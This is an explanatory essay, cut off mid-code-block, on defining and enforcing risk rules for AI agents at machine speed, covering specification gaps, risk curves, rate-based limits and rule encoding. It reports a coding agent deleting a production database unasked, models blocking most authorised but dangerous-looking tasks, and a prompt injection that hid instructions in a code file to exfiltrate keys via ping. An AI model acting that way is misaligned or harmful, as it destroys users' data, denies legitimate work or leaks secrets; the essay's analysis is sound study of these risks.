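# Whether people can define and revise risk precisely enough for agents that act at machine speed

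## What agents, risk rules and enforcement are

An agent is a system, now usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little human input. A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are programs that run a command, change a database, issue a refund or send a message. An action is one step that has an effect outside the model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses much the same definition.

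Organisations that deploy agents also give them rules about risk, such as which customers may have a refund, which files are off limits and which commands need a person's consent. People write these rules and have to correct them when they turn out to be wrong. An agent may take its next action before anyone has finished reading about the last one, so people must either get a rule right beforehand or correct it before the harm mounts up.

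### A coding agent at work

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that deleting the database and its backups took nine seconds and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a program for writing code, and was working on a routine task. Nobody had told it to delete a database. Abdelwahab writes on the blog of Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, that the agent chose deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data.

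Agents of this kind work in a loop. Someone types a request, such as to fix a failing test. A program sends the request and everything so far in the session to the model, which replies with a tool call, such as a command to run. The program runs the command, adds the result to the session and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) timed this loop using logs from 43 developers, covering about 430,000 tool calls made between September 2025 and June 2026. The median request needed two tool calls, but the mean was 10.8, and 1% of requests needed 113 or more. Half of all requests finished within 38 seconds, while the slowest 1% took about 44 minutes or longer. The median step took 4.9 seconds of model time and 0.1 seconds of tool time, so a new action typically arrives about every five seconds.

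Other measurements are similar. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied open-source developers who publish their session logs. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (the stretch of work between two messages from the user) lasted about 20 seconds, and one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Anthropic reported a median of about 45 seconds across all interactive use of the product.

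Those are single agents with a person at the keyboard. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor set thousands of agents to build a web browser together. They made 10 million tool calls in a week, an average of about 16 a second, and the system needed no human intervention once it had started. "Machine speed" here means any rate of action too high for a person to assess each action before it takes effect. The browser project was far past that threshold, and a single agent that takes a step every five seconds is arguably past it too, if the action takes any thought to judge.

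Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, attributes roughly 70% of planning decisions to people, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which command to run. Deleting a database to clear an obstacle is an execution decision. People also can't count on the agent to ask first, since Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

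### Deciding, writing down, enforcing

Keeping an agent within acceptable risk involves three jobs. Somebody has to decide what is too risky, and somebody has to write that decision down in ordinary language or in code. The third job, enforcement, is making the agent's actions conform to what they wrote. One job can be done well while another is done badly.

A security hole in Claude Code illustrates this separation. The developers sensibly decided that commands that might send data to unknown destinations should wait for a person's approval. They then wrote a list of commands that could run without approval and included `ping`, a small utility for testing whether another computer responds. But `ping` looks up the address it is given, and that lookup can carry data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how an attacker could hide instructions in a code file, get the agent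 to read secret keys from the user's machine, and send them out in the lookup. The approval system applied the list correctly, but the list should not have included `ping`.

In the same paper, an authorised user, an administrator or an application developer sets the policy, and a reference monitor, a component through which every action must pass, permits or rejects each action according to that policy. The paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended, and it leaves that as an open research problem. If a security violation means a prohibited action that went through, then an action that the policy wrongly permits does not count as a violation, and enforcement can be perfect however much harm such actions cause.

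Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and also divided the field into specification, verification (checking a plan against the specification) and enforcement. They call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Even these figures understate the difficulty of defining risk, because a translation benchmark starts from a requirement that somebody has already settled, whereas people defining risk must first decide what to require.

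### Written policy, required policy and the gap between them

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, give the distinction a precise form, which they adapt from the older study of access control. Let Σ be the set of possible states and A the set of possible actions. A policy is a function

ψ : Σ × A → {permit, deny}

A state includes the database records, the conversation so far and the system's configuration. An action is a tool call with its arguments, so cancelling a reservation with a refund and cancelling it without one are different actions. The policy applies to the action and the state together, because deleting a database may be fine on a test machine but ruinous on a live one.

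Two such functions matter. The written policy is the one induced by the rules actually given to the agent or to the system that checks it. The required policy is the one the people responsible would endorse if every case were put to them. The specification gap (Choi and colleagues call it the policy gap) is the set of pairs on which the two disagree:

Gap = {(σ, a) : written(σ, a) ≠ required(σ, a)}

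The written policy can disagree with the required policy in two ways. It can permit something the required policy would deny, as it did with `ping`, which resulted in a leak. Or it can deny something the required policy would permit, so that someone doesn't get what they were due. The definition also treats all pairs alike, although in practice one pair may come up every hour and another only once in a decade, but with a far worse outcome.

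Nobody has the required policy as a document, and the test cases built by Choi and colleagues show why this is a problem. They built the cases from τ-bench, a public benchmark in which a language model serves simulated customers of an invented airline and an invented shop. Audits had found tasks where the benchmark's answer key contradicted its policy document. The usual repair is to change the answer key, but Choi and colleagues kept the key and declared the document faulty. Both choices are coherent, and nothing in the key or the document settles which is right. With a real airline, someone with the authority to speak for it would have to say which is right.

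### The airline's compensation clause

One of the contradictions concerns compensation for delayed flights. The airline's document restricts compensation to customers who hold silver or gold status, have travel insurance or fly business class. It then lets the agent offer a certificate of $50 per passenger if the customer complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel the reservation". Choi and colleagues think the airline meant to compensate people for the delay itself and included the condition about changing or cancelling by accident. An agent that follows the document literally therefore denies compensation to eligible customers who are content to keep their booking.

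| Customer with a delayed flight | Written policy | Required policy |
|---|---|---|
| Silver member, alone, wants to change the flight | Pay $50 | Pay $50 |
| Silver member, party of three, keeps the booking | Refuse | Pay $150 |
| Insured, alone, complains while booking another trip | Refuse | Pay $50 |
| Economy, no status or insurance, wants to change | Refuse | Refuse |

The party of three and the insured traveller come from Choi and colleagues' test cases, and the other two customers are there for contrast. Only the rows where the columns differ are in the gap. Someone who tested the clause only on customers who want to change their flights would find nothing wrong with it.

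The corrected wording makes compensation depend on a confirmed delay plus either status or insurance, and says that a wish to change or cancel is irrelevant. It closes the gap for both travellers above, but a correction can open a new gap, and this one leaves out business class. Read literally, the new clause means the agent must refuse a delayed business-class passenger with neither status nor insurance, whom it could have paid under the old document if the passenger asked for a change. The airline may or may not want that.

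### Breaking the rule and following a wrong one

Choi and colleagues separate two kinds of failure. In an execution failure, the agent breaks the written policy, for instance by paying a customer without confirming that the flight was late. In an alignment failure, it follows the written policy but violates the required one, for example when it refuses the party of three.

Execution failures and faulty rules need different remedies. A more capable model, or a runtime monitor that blocks forbidden actions before they run, can reduce execution failures. Neither corrects a faulty clause, and both may make the agent apply it more consistently. In the airline tests built around faulty clauses, Gemini 3 Pro reached the intended outcome about 1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 about 30%, before Choi and colleagues added any means of correcting the rules. A monitor that enforced the compensation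 clause as written would have blocked the correct payment as well as the incorrect ones.

Lin saw the same thing in the browser project. An instruction to implement the technical standards for web pages was so vague that agents worked extensively on features hardly anyone uses. The team had assumed the speed would be acceptable, but it was only after they wrote down that requirement and enforced time limits. Lin attributes these flaws to the instructions, which the agents had followed exactly.

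Real incidents do not always fit one category. The PocketOS agent went beyond anything its user had asked for, which looks like an execution failure. But Railway's rules allowed the deletion. Railway had two written policies for the same action. Its programming interface, through which software sends it commands, carried out deletions immediately, while its website delayed them for 48 hours. The agent used the programming interface.

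### Three speeds

The first speed is that of the agents: a step every few seconds for one of them, many steps a second for a fleet.

Automatic checks are faster still, since a program can compare an action with a precise rule in milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues provide an indirect measure from everyday use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They calculated how much of the time around each tool call was not spent running the tool itself. This overhead includes permission approval and scheduling, among other things. The median was 0.13 seconds, but for the slowest 1% of calls it was 10 seconds or more. They suspect that approvals, human or automatic, explain much of the delay in those slowest calls.

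Revising a rule takes time because people have to notice the harm, trace it to a clause, agree on what the clause should have said, and then encode, test and release the new version. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its programming interface to match its website, so every deletion now waits 48 hours. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying it made the change the same week it posted about the incident. That is quick by most standards, but it still took days, while the deletion took nine seconds. The number of people available to review agents' work is also limited. OpenAI reports that as the volume of code grew with its own use of coding agents, human capacity to check it became the bottleneck.

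The revision delay is the time from the first harmful action a rule wrongly allows to the moment a corrected rule is in force. If agents act at a rate *r*, the rule wrongly allows a share *g* of their actions, and the delay is *D*, then about *r* × *g* × *D* harmful actions get through before the correction. Checking actions faster doesn't reduce this number, because it changes none of the three quantities. The browser fleet takes 16 actions a second. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule wrongly allows one action in 100,000 and that revision takes three days. About 40 harmful actions would then get through.

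The product is a poor guide when a single action does the damage, as at PocketOS. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic classed 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million tool calls as apparently irreversible, though the classifier was a Claude model and could not see everything Anthropic's customers had built around the agent. Even a very quick revision comes too late for those actions, so either the written policy has to be right the first time or something else has to contain the loss.

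The question is whether people can narrow the specification gap enough before agents start work, and close the rest quickly enough afterwards, to keep the harm done in the meantime to a level they would accept.

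## Defining how much risk is acceptable

Before people can write a rule that keeps harm to an acceptable level, they need a way to state what harm is possible and how likely it is. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the standard engineering definition of risk, which suits agents well, and much better than the tables organisations often use. A limit on the risk of a single action also means something quite different when a machine takes a hundred actions a second.

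### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the analysis is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Suppose an agent tidies a company's files every night. It has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting a file somebody still wants, which would cost an hour of work. It also has a one-in-ten-million chance of deleting the live database, which would cost 10,000 hours. People often define risk as probability times consequence, which makes these two risks equal, at 0.001 hours of work each. Kaplan and Garrick call this formula misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance. They prefer to say that risk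 is probability *and* consequence.

Keeping the two separate lets people set different limits for different sizes of harm. For each level of damage, they can add up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of these totals a risk curve. The company might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing an hour's work but require the chance of losing more than a week's work to be less than one in a hundred million.

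Critics of a large study of nuclear reactor safety objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so any finite analysis leaves some out. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category called "other" for everything nobody has thought of. People then have to give that category a probability, and they can always use the fact that nothing in it has happened yet as evidence.

They also hold that risk depends on what the observer knows. When somebody in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox, the man, unaware of it, would have said that reaching inside carried no risk. Similarly, a customer of PocketOS's cloud host who knew only about the website's 48-hour delay on deletions would have thought deletion much safer than it was.

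### Tables that rank risks

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a risk curve. A risk matrix is a table with categories of likelihood on one side, categories of severity on the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also give a smaller risk the higher rating, and two users can reach opposite ratings of the same risk.

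Tables do worst when severe events are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's argument with a two-by-two table that rates a hazard low if its frequency and severity are both low, and medium if only one of them is high. If frequency equals 0.75 minus severity and the line between low and high is 0.5, a hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.375 each rates as low, and the product of the two is about 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 rates as medium, but its product is only 0.065. In this example every medium hazard has a smaller product than every low one, so the table ranks them in the wrong order even by this crude measure, which Kaplan and Garrick rejected.

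The practical effect of this is less clear. Vatanpour and colleagues built a table for twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry, using Canadian data in which frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81). The table's low band covered a thousandfold range of risk, but no real infection was placed in a higher band than a riskier one. They found a misranking only after adding hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that such tables should inform decisions but not determine them. Careless design makes the problem worse. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the papers it covers coloured their tables inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones.

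*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells another of Cox's examples, which is closer to the situation of agents. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the one-ounce leaks would be rated negligible in severity. They would therefore be classed as a medium risk and the ten-pound leak as a high risk, even though the one-ounce leaks add up to about 52 pounds a week, five times as much.

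A fleet of agents can make almost any small harm frequent, and a risk matrix provides no way to add small harms up. The international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists among the method's limitations that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one.

Researchers who label agents' actions by risk also mostly leave out repetition. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses trained annotators to sort 4,939 actions on 193 websites into three risk levels. Adding an item to a shopping cart is low risk because it is minor and reversible, while sending an email is high risk. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scheme with six factors: how harmful the action's direct output is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can intercept the action,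 and whether anyone can undo it. Neither scheme counts how often an agent repeats an action, so a low-risk action keeps the same label even if the agent does it ten thousand times.

### What speed does to a limit

One way to set a risk limit for a single action is to compare the penalties for the two possible mistakes. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to sending an action to a person for review and 50 to letting through an action that should have been blocked. If *p* is the chance that an action should be blocked, the average penalty for letting it run is 50*p*, so review has the lower penalty whenever *p* is above 1 in 50. If the ratio between the penalties were 500, the limit would be 1 in 500. Turan acknowledges that the ratio is a choice and that the results depend on it.

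Any limit of this kind applies to one action at a time. If each action has a chance *p* of causing harm and an agent takes *r* actions per unit of time, harm occurs on average once every 1/(*p* × *r*) units of time. A one-in-a-million chance of harm per action sounds strict. At that rate, a person who takes 100 actions a day would cause harm about once in 27 years, while a fleet of agents that takes 100 actions a second would do so about once every 2.8 hours, or roughly 3,200 times a year.

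| Who acts | Rate | Average time between harms at one in a million | Chance per action that gives one harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 100 a day | 27 years | 1 in 37,000 |
| One coding agent, running continuously | 1 every 5 seconds | 58 days | 1 in 6.3 million |
| The Cursor browser fleet | 16 a second | 17 hours | 1 in 500 million |
| A larger fleet | 100 a second | 2.8 hours | 1 in 3.2 billion |

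The last column shows the per-action limit needed to keep the same protection over a year. An organisation that applies its old limit for human staff to the larger fleet of agents will have roughly 86,000 times as much harm (the ratio of the two rates), even if every agent is as careful as the person it replaced.

A limit therefore needs to specify a time period. A Hoover Institution paper on risk analysis includes one in its simplest definition of risk, the probability that a system or procedure fails "in a given time frame". Suppose an airline's agent may pay up to $150 in compensation at a time. At 20 payments a day it can lose at most $3,000 a day, but at one payment a second it can lose about $13 million a day. A limit of $5,000 an hour would prevent that. But if the compensation rule is wrong and nobody notices, the agent can still pay out $840,000 in a week without exceeding the hourly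 limit, so the airline also needs a limit on the total.

A limit on how often incidents happen needs a per-action limit too, because a rule that allowed one incident a year would have allowed the PocketOS deletion, as long as it happened only once. The per-action limit guards against one ruinous action, a second limit against a burst of small ones, and a third against harm that builds up slowly. Caps on spending and on the rate of action are the usual way to enforce the second and third.

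### How much testing a limit needs

Choosing one in a million as a limit is easy, but showing that an agent meets it takes a great deal of evidence. Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true chance is below *p*, people need enough trials for that figure to fall to 5%:

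(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. The calculation also gives an upper limit on the probability of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, because a long record without surprises limits how likely a surprise can be, as long as the conditions stay the same.

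Agents' speed makes this testing easier. A person taking 100 actions a day would need about 82 years to complete three million trials, while the fleet, at 100 actions a second, would need about 8.3 hours. No human workforce has had to pass such a test before starting a job, but an organisation that can run its agents safely in a copy of its systems could complete one overnight.

The advantage disappears, however, if the limit is set per unit of time. Suppose the organisation will accept one harm a year from the larger fleet. The chance of harm per action then has to be below 1 in 3.2 billion, and the test requires about 9.5 billion trials, or three years of work for the same fleet. A fleet of any speed has to run for about 3*T* without a failure to show that harm comes less than once in a period *T*, because a faster fleet completes more trials but needs proportionally more of them. The test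 can finish sooner only if it runs at a higher rate than the agents will work at in use, for example with many more copies.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but an agent that misunderstands a request may get every step of it wrong. The logs from the previous section averaged 10.8 tool calls per request, so three million actions would come from about 280,000 requests. If failures depend on the request, the evidence supports a limit of only about 1 in 93,000 requests. Running the same request again adds even less evidence, since the agent may respond in much the same way each time.

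The trials must also resemble real use. An airline could test its compensation clause on three million simulated customers who all want to change their flights, find no failures, and still learn nothing about customers who want to keep their bookings. Whoever scores the test must also be able to recognise a failure. A program that scores the results against the written policy will never detect faults in the policy itself, so people have to judge at least some of the cases. That only works if they agree with each other.

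### Whether people agree on which actions are risky

In the agent-safety datasets of 2025 and 2026, human annotators agree fairly well. Shang and colleagues had three people label each of 84 agent actions as safe or unsafe. The raw agreement was 88.9%, but annotators who guessed would also agree quite often, so researchers usually report a corrected figure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

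Here 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Versions include Fleiss' kappa, for three or more raters, and the closely related Krippendorff's alpha. Shang and colleagues report an alpha of 0.759, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement.

Other studies found similar levels of agreement. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same safe or unsafe label to 128 of 160 records of agents at work (80%). In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two professionals labelled 198 outputs, and their kappa had a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.85. Experts in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.82 when they marked which steps were harmful.

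Agreement between annotators depends heavily on how much the researchers settle beforehand. The two annotators in *LPS-Bench* (2026) disagreed on only 6 of 216 records, but they had safety criteria written for each case. Agreement is lower when people have to explain what went wrong. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students matched the final labels about 85% of the time on the source of a risk and on the harm it caused, but only 60% to 72% on how the agent had failed.

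Nearly all of these annotators worked from written definitions, and many also had training or practice. Their agreement shows that people can apply a definition consistently, but it is much weaker evidence that they would choose the same one.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three annotators read descriptions of 120 software tools and agreed closely on what each tool does (an alpha of 0.88 for the type of action). Yan also asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day, and they often disagreed about what to allow. In one group, 34 people saw the same plain description of every action and had to allow or refuse each one. Twelve let the agent read their recent bank transactions, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Seven let it announce publicly that they were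 travelling, while 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. None of these actions was part of the task, so Yan treated refusal as the right answer every time, but many participants evidently used a different standard.

A larger survey, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), found a similar spread when it asked 203 Americans which data a future assistant could share with various apps. On average, participants chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests and "never share" for 3%. For finance requests, the figures were 22% and 17%. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, notes that few requests got the same answer from everyone, and that one person might share a piece of data with one app but withhold it from another.

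Turan's study is the most direct attempt to measure disagreement about which actions are risky, but no people took part as reviewers. Language models played all three, with instructions to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. They labelled 125 actions by coding agents and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which is moderate agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Turan had deliberately chosen many borderline cases and had given the reviewers different attitudes, so a low figure was likely from the start. The result illustrates how much a person's tolerance for risk could change the labels, but it can't tell anyone how much real reviewers differ. (Turan also models how reviewers tire, which is a separate matter.)

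Some of the disagreement may come from the word "risky", which can mean either that an action looks dangerous or that nobody authorised it. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two meanings by using several versions of the same task, including some that looked dangerous but were authorised and others that looked routine but were not. Human checkers labelled a subset of these tasks twice, independently, and agreed on 92% to 99.5% of the checks. Models were less reliable at acting on this distinction. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked dangerous. For policy writers, "is this agent allowed to do this here?" is probably a better question to ask people than "is this risky?".

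### Whose attitude to risk an agent should follow

Even with a better question, Yan's 34 participants would not all have given the same answer, so somebody has to decide whose answer counts. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An agent chooses on behalf of people, but it is often unclear whether those people are its individual users or the designers and regulators who decide how thousands of agents will behave. Until somebody decides which group counts, the same agent may have two required policies.

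Thoma uses an example to show that the two groups can reasonably want different things. A rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first. It has a 50% chance of saving three people at the second and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects that many people would choose the first, and considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral. Preferring a safer option with a lower average is called risk aversion.

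Now suppose a designer has to set a single rule for 100 such choices. Always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people, while always going to the second saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. The cautious choice looked reasonable for one coordinator on one day, but as a rule it will almost certainly save fewer people. Thoma argues that, from the designer's position, an agent should be risk neutral, meaning it should choose the option with the best average outcome.

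The argument's strength depends on the number of choices. Thoma also considers a version in which the second accident offers only a 34% chance of saving three people, an average of 1.02 people saved. Over 100 choices, the bolder rule would save fewer people than the cautious one about 46% of the time, so a designer might still reasonably hesitate. That figure drops below 0.5% only after roughly 33,000 choices. No human coordinator makes anywhere near that many, but a fleet taking 100 actions a second would make them in under six minutes.

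The argument also depends on Thoma's assumption that the outcomes are independent, which often won't be true of agents. Copies of one model that follow the same rule can all make the same mistake at once. If the 100 rescues at the second accident all succeeded or failed together, the bolder rule would save either 300 people or nobody. The designer would then face the coordinator's gamble with a hundred times as much at stake, and caution would be as reasonable as before.

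One reply to the problem is that it makes little practical difference, because users may benefit from a common rule and so agree to the one a designer would choose. With self-driving cars, for example, everyone might pick a selfish setting even though they would all prefer that everyone picked a considerate one. Thoma accepts this reply when the machines affect one another. The rescue choices are independent, however, so a cautious user gains nothing from giving up caution. Another reply is that users and designers share responsibility. Thoma answers that sharing responsibility doesn't settle which rule to build, and that it would be unfair to blame designers for deaths caused by users' caution, or users for gambles they would never have taken.

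There are good arguments both for following users' attitudes to risk and for following designers'. Reasonable people differ about risk, so a company that imposes one attitude on everybody takes a decision away from them, and adjustable settings would give it back. Users are also closer to the harm and may have to live with the memory of it. On the other hand, designers make thousands of choices at once and can't easily ignore the total. It is also partly luck which user's machine meets a dangerous situation, so it is odd to hold that user responsible. Thoma concludes that either answer has a serious drawback, because following users leads to worse results overall, and following designers gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make. Thoma adds that the usual way to design artificial agents, maximising the average value of some objective, already favours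 the designer's answer, often without anyone having argued for it.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán take up the same question for today's agents in Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a set of three papers that OpenAI helped fund. They compare two models of the relationship between an agent and its user. The agent may be a proxy, which suggests that it should copy the user's attitude to risk, or an off-the-shelf tool, whose behaviour the maker fixes before the buyer decides whether to use it. They point out that a reckless agent can expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability, so developers have their own interest in how much risk it takes. They also examine how developers could learn a user's attitude to risk, and argue that some ways of asking people are much more reliable than others.

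The different kinds of limit suggest a partial solution. Users could decide how cautious an agent should be in a single choice that mainly affects themselves, such as whether it may read their bank transactions. Developers and the organisations that run fleets would set the limits per hour and in total, which no individual user can see. This would not help with Thoma's rescue centre, where the single choice and the total conflict directly. An agent's speed also affects who counts as a user and who counts as a designer. Thoma notes that individuals who face the same risky choice very often may also have reason to be risk neutral about it. A company running a hundred actions a second is in that position within minutes, even if it thinks of itself as an ordinary customer.

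## Writing the definition as rules a computer can check

Once someone has decided what agents may do, people have to put the decision into words and then into a form that a program can evaluate. A colleague can follow the instruction "Do not delete production data without approval" because they know that production data are the data a live service runs on. A program can apply it only if it has a record of which data those are, which commands delete them and what counts as approval. Supplying these details takes a kind of judgement that lawyers debated long before agents existed.

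### Why written rules run out

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is doubtful whether it covers a bicycle or an electric toy car, and the word "vehicle" alone doesn't settle the question. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of unclear ones, a feature Hart called open texture.

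Hart argued that rule makers can't remove the fringe because they can't foresee every combination of facts and because their aims are incomplete. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park and were willing to exclude cars to get it. They had never weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars, so they hadn't decided whether to allow them. This is a problem for the idea of a required policy, which assumes that the people responsible have an answer for every case. In some cases they would have to decide on the spot, and they might decide differently a month later. Careful drafting can't close that part of the specification gap, because they haven't yet decided what the rule should require.

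Clear cases can cause trouble as well. When Hart first published the example in 1958, Lon Fuller replied by imagining patriots who want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule makers may not object to it. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply even the core of a rule without thinking about its purpose. Defenders of Hart answer that the rule does cover the truck and gives a bad result. The dispute makes little difference for a program, which has only the rule's wording and would exclude the truck on either view.

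*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a 2018 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, applies a related idea from economics to AI. A contract is incomplete if it leaves open what the parties should do in some circumstances. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because foreseeing everything is impossible and writing it all down would cost too much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. In their example, a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path. A human mover would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it, because law and social norms supply the terms that the contract left out.

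The robot in that example maximises a numerical reward and has no other knowledge to draw on. An agent built on a language model has learned a lot about vases from human writing and will usually walk around them too, although the deletion of PocketOS's database shows that it can't be relied on to do so. A program that checks the agent's actions against a written rule has none of that knowledge, so in today's systems the checker resembles the robot of 2018 more than the agent does.

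### When precision is worth its cost

If no rule can be complete, people have to choose how precise to make each one. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards* analyzes this choice in economic terms. A law can forbid driving above 55 miles an hour, which is a rule, or forbid driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard. Kaplow distinguishes them by whether somebody works out what the law requires before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as a court usually does with a standard. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply, because a standard requires thought in each case.

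It follows that rules pay off when the same kind of case comes up often. If *F* is the cost of writing and *c* the cost of applying the result to one case, a rule is cheaper once the number of cases *n* is large enough:

n > (F_rule − F_standard) / (c_standard − c_rule)

Suppose a detailed rule takes 40 hours to work out and a standard takes one hour to write. If a person needs three minutes to judge a case under the standard and a program applies the rule almost instantly, the rule takes less total time after 780 cases. A clerk who meets one such case every working day would take about three years to reach that number, while Cursor's browser-building fleet, at 16 actions a second, would take 49 seconds.

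Kaplow's saving appears only if the cases have enough in common for one rule to decide them. An agent's 780 actions may arise in 780 different situations, so the fact that agents do something often may not be enough reason to write a detailed rule for it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can declare in advance which permissions it needs. An agent gets a new task with each request, and the right permissions change with the task.

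Timing also matters more for agents than for drivers. A court can decide after a crash that a driver's speed was excessive and order compensation. But if an agent's deletion can't be undone, a person or a program has to decide what the standard requires before the command runs. A language model might do that with little effort, which would lower *c* for standards and shift the comparison back in their favor.

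### When different people encode the same law

Even a rule that looks precise leaves choices to whoever turns it into code. Shay, Hartzog and colleagues demonstrated this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which they presented in 2013. They recorded a real car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data, along with the speed limits, to 52 programmers. Working alone, each programmer wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while another issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

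Speed limits are among the most exact laws, and nobody disputed the measurements, but the programmers still had to decide how far over the limit a car must go, and for how long, to commit an offence. They also had to decide when one offence ends and the next begins. If a sensor takes a reading every second, ten minutes of speeding could count as one offence or 600. Police officers rarely have to make that choice because they stop the car once.

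Shay and colleagues also varied the instructions. They asked one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent, and the first group's programs issued far more tickets. A third group received a software specification that had been through legal review. Its programs still differed from one another, but less than the other groups' did. The specification helped because somebody with legal knowledge had made the hidden choices once, in writing, before anyone began to program.

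The programmers had no legal training, but people with legal training also produced different versions. For *Encoding Legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had them independently convert the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into executable code. Checking, partly by hand and partly by software, that everyone had followed the same coding conventions made the versions significantly more similar. The remaining differences needed legal work, because sentences could be parsed in two ways or a term depended on another part of the Act or on another statute. Witt and colleagues concluded that people can resolve many of these problems by asking how a court would read the provision. Others can't be resolved until a case arises, because the answer depends on its facts, which is Hart's point about the toy car.

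Shared conventions make encodings more alike but not more correct, since two coders can follow the same convention and misread a rule in the same way. Disagreement between coders is still a useful warning, but most organisations have only one person encode each rule, so they never see how a second person would have written it. Having two people encode an important rule separately, then looking for actions on which their programs disagree, would reveal some of the hidden choices with modest extra effort.

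### From a sentence to a checkable rule

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write policies for agents in Datalog, a language that computer scientists first developed for querying databases. One of their examples denies any call to a protected interface that has no approval. The instruction about production data takes the same form:

```
Deny(a) :- Deletes(a, d), Production(d), not Approved(a).
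```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The program denies action *a* if *a* deletes some data *d*, *d* is production data, and there is no approval for *a*. It checks these conditions against a set of recorded facts, such as `Production(customers)`.

Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon Web Services released as open source, expresses the same thing like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"DeleteData", resource)
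when   { resource.environment == "production" }
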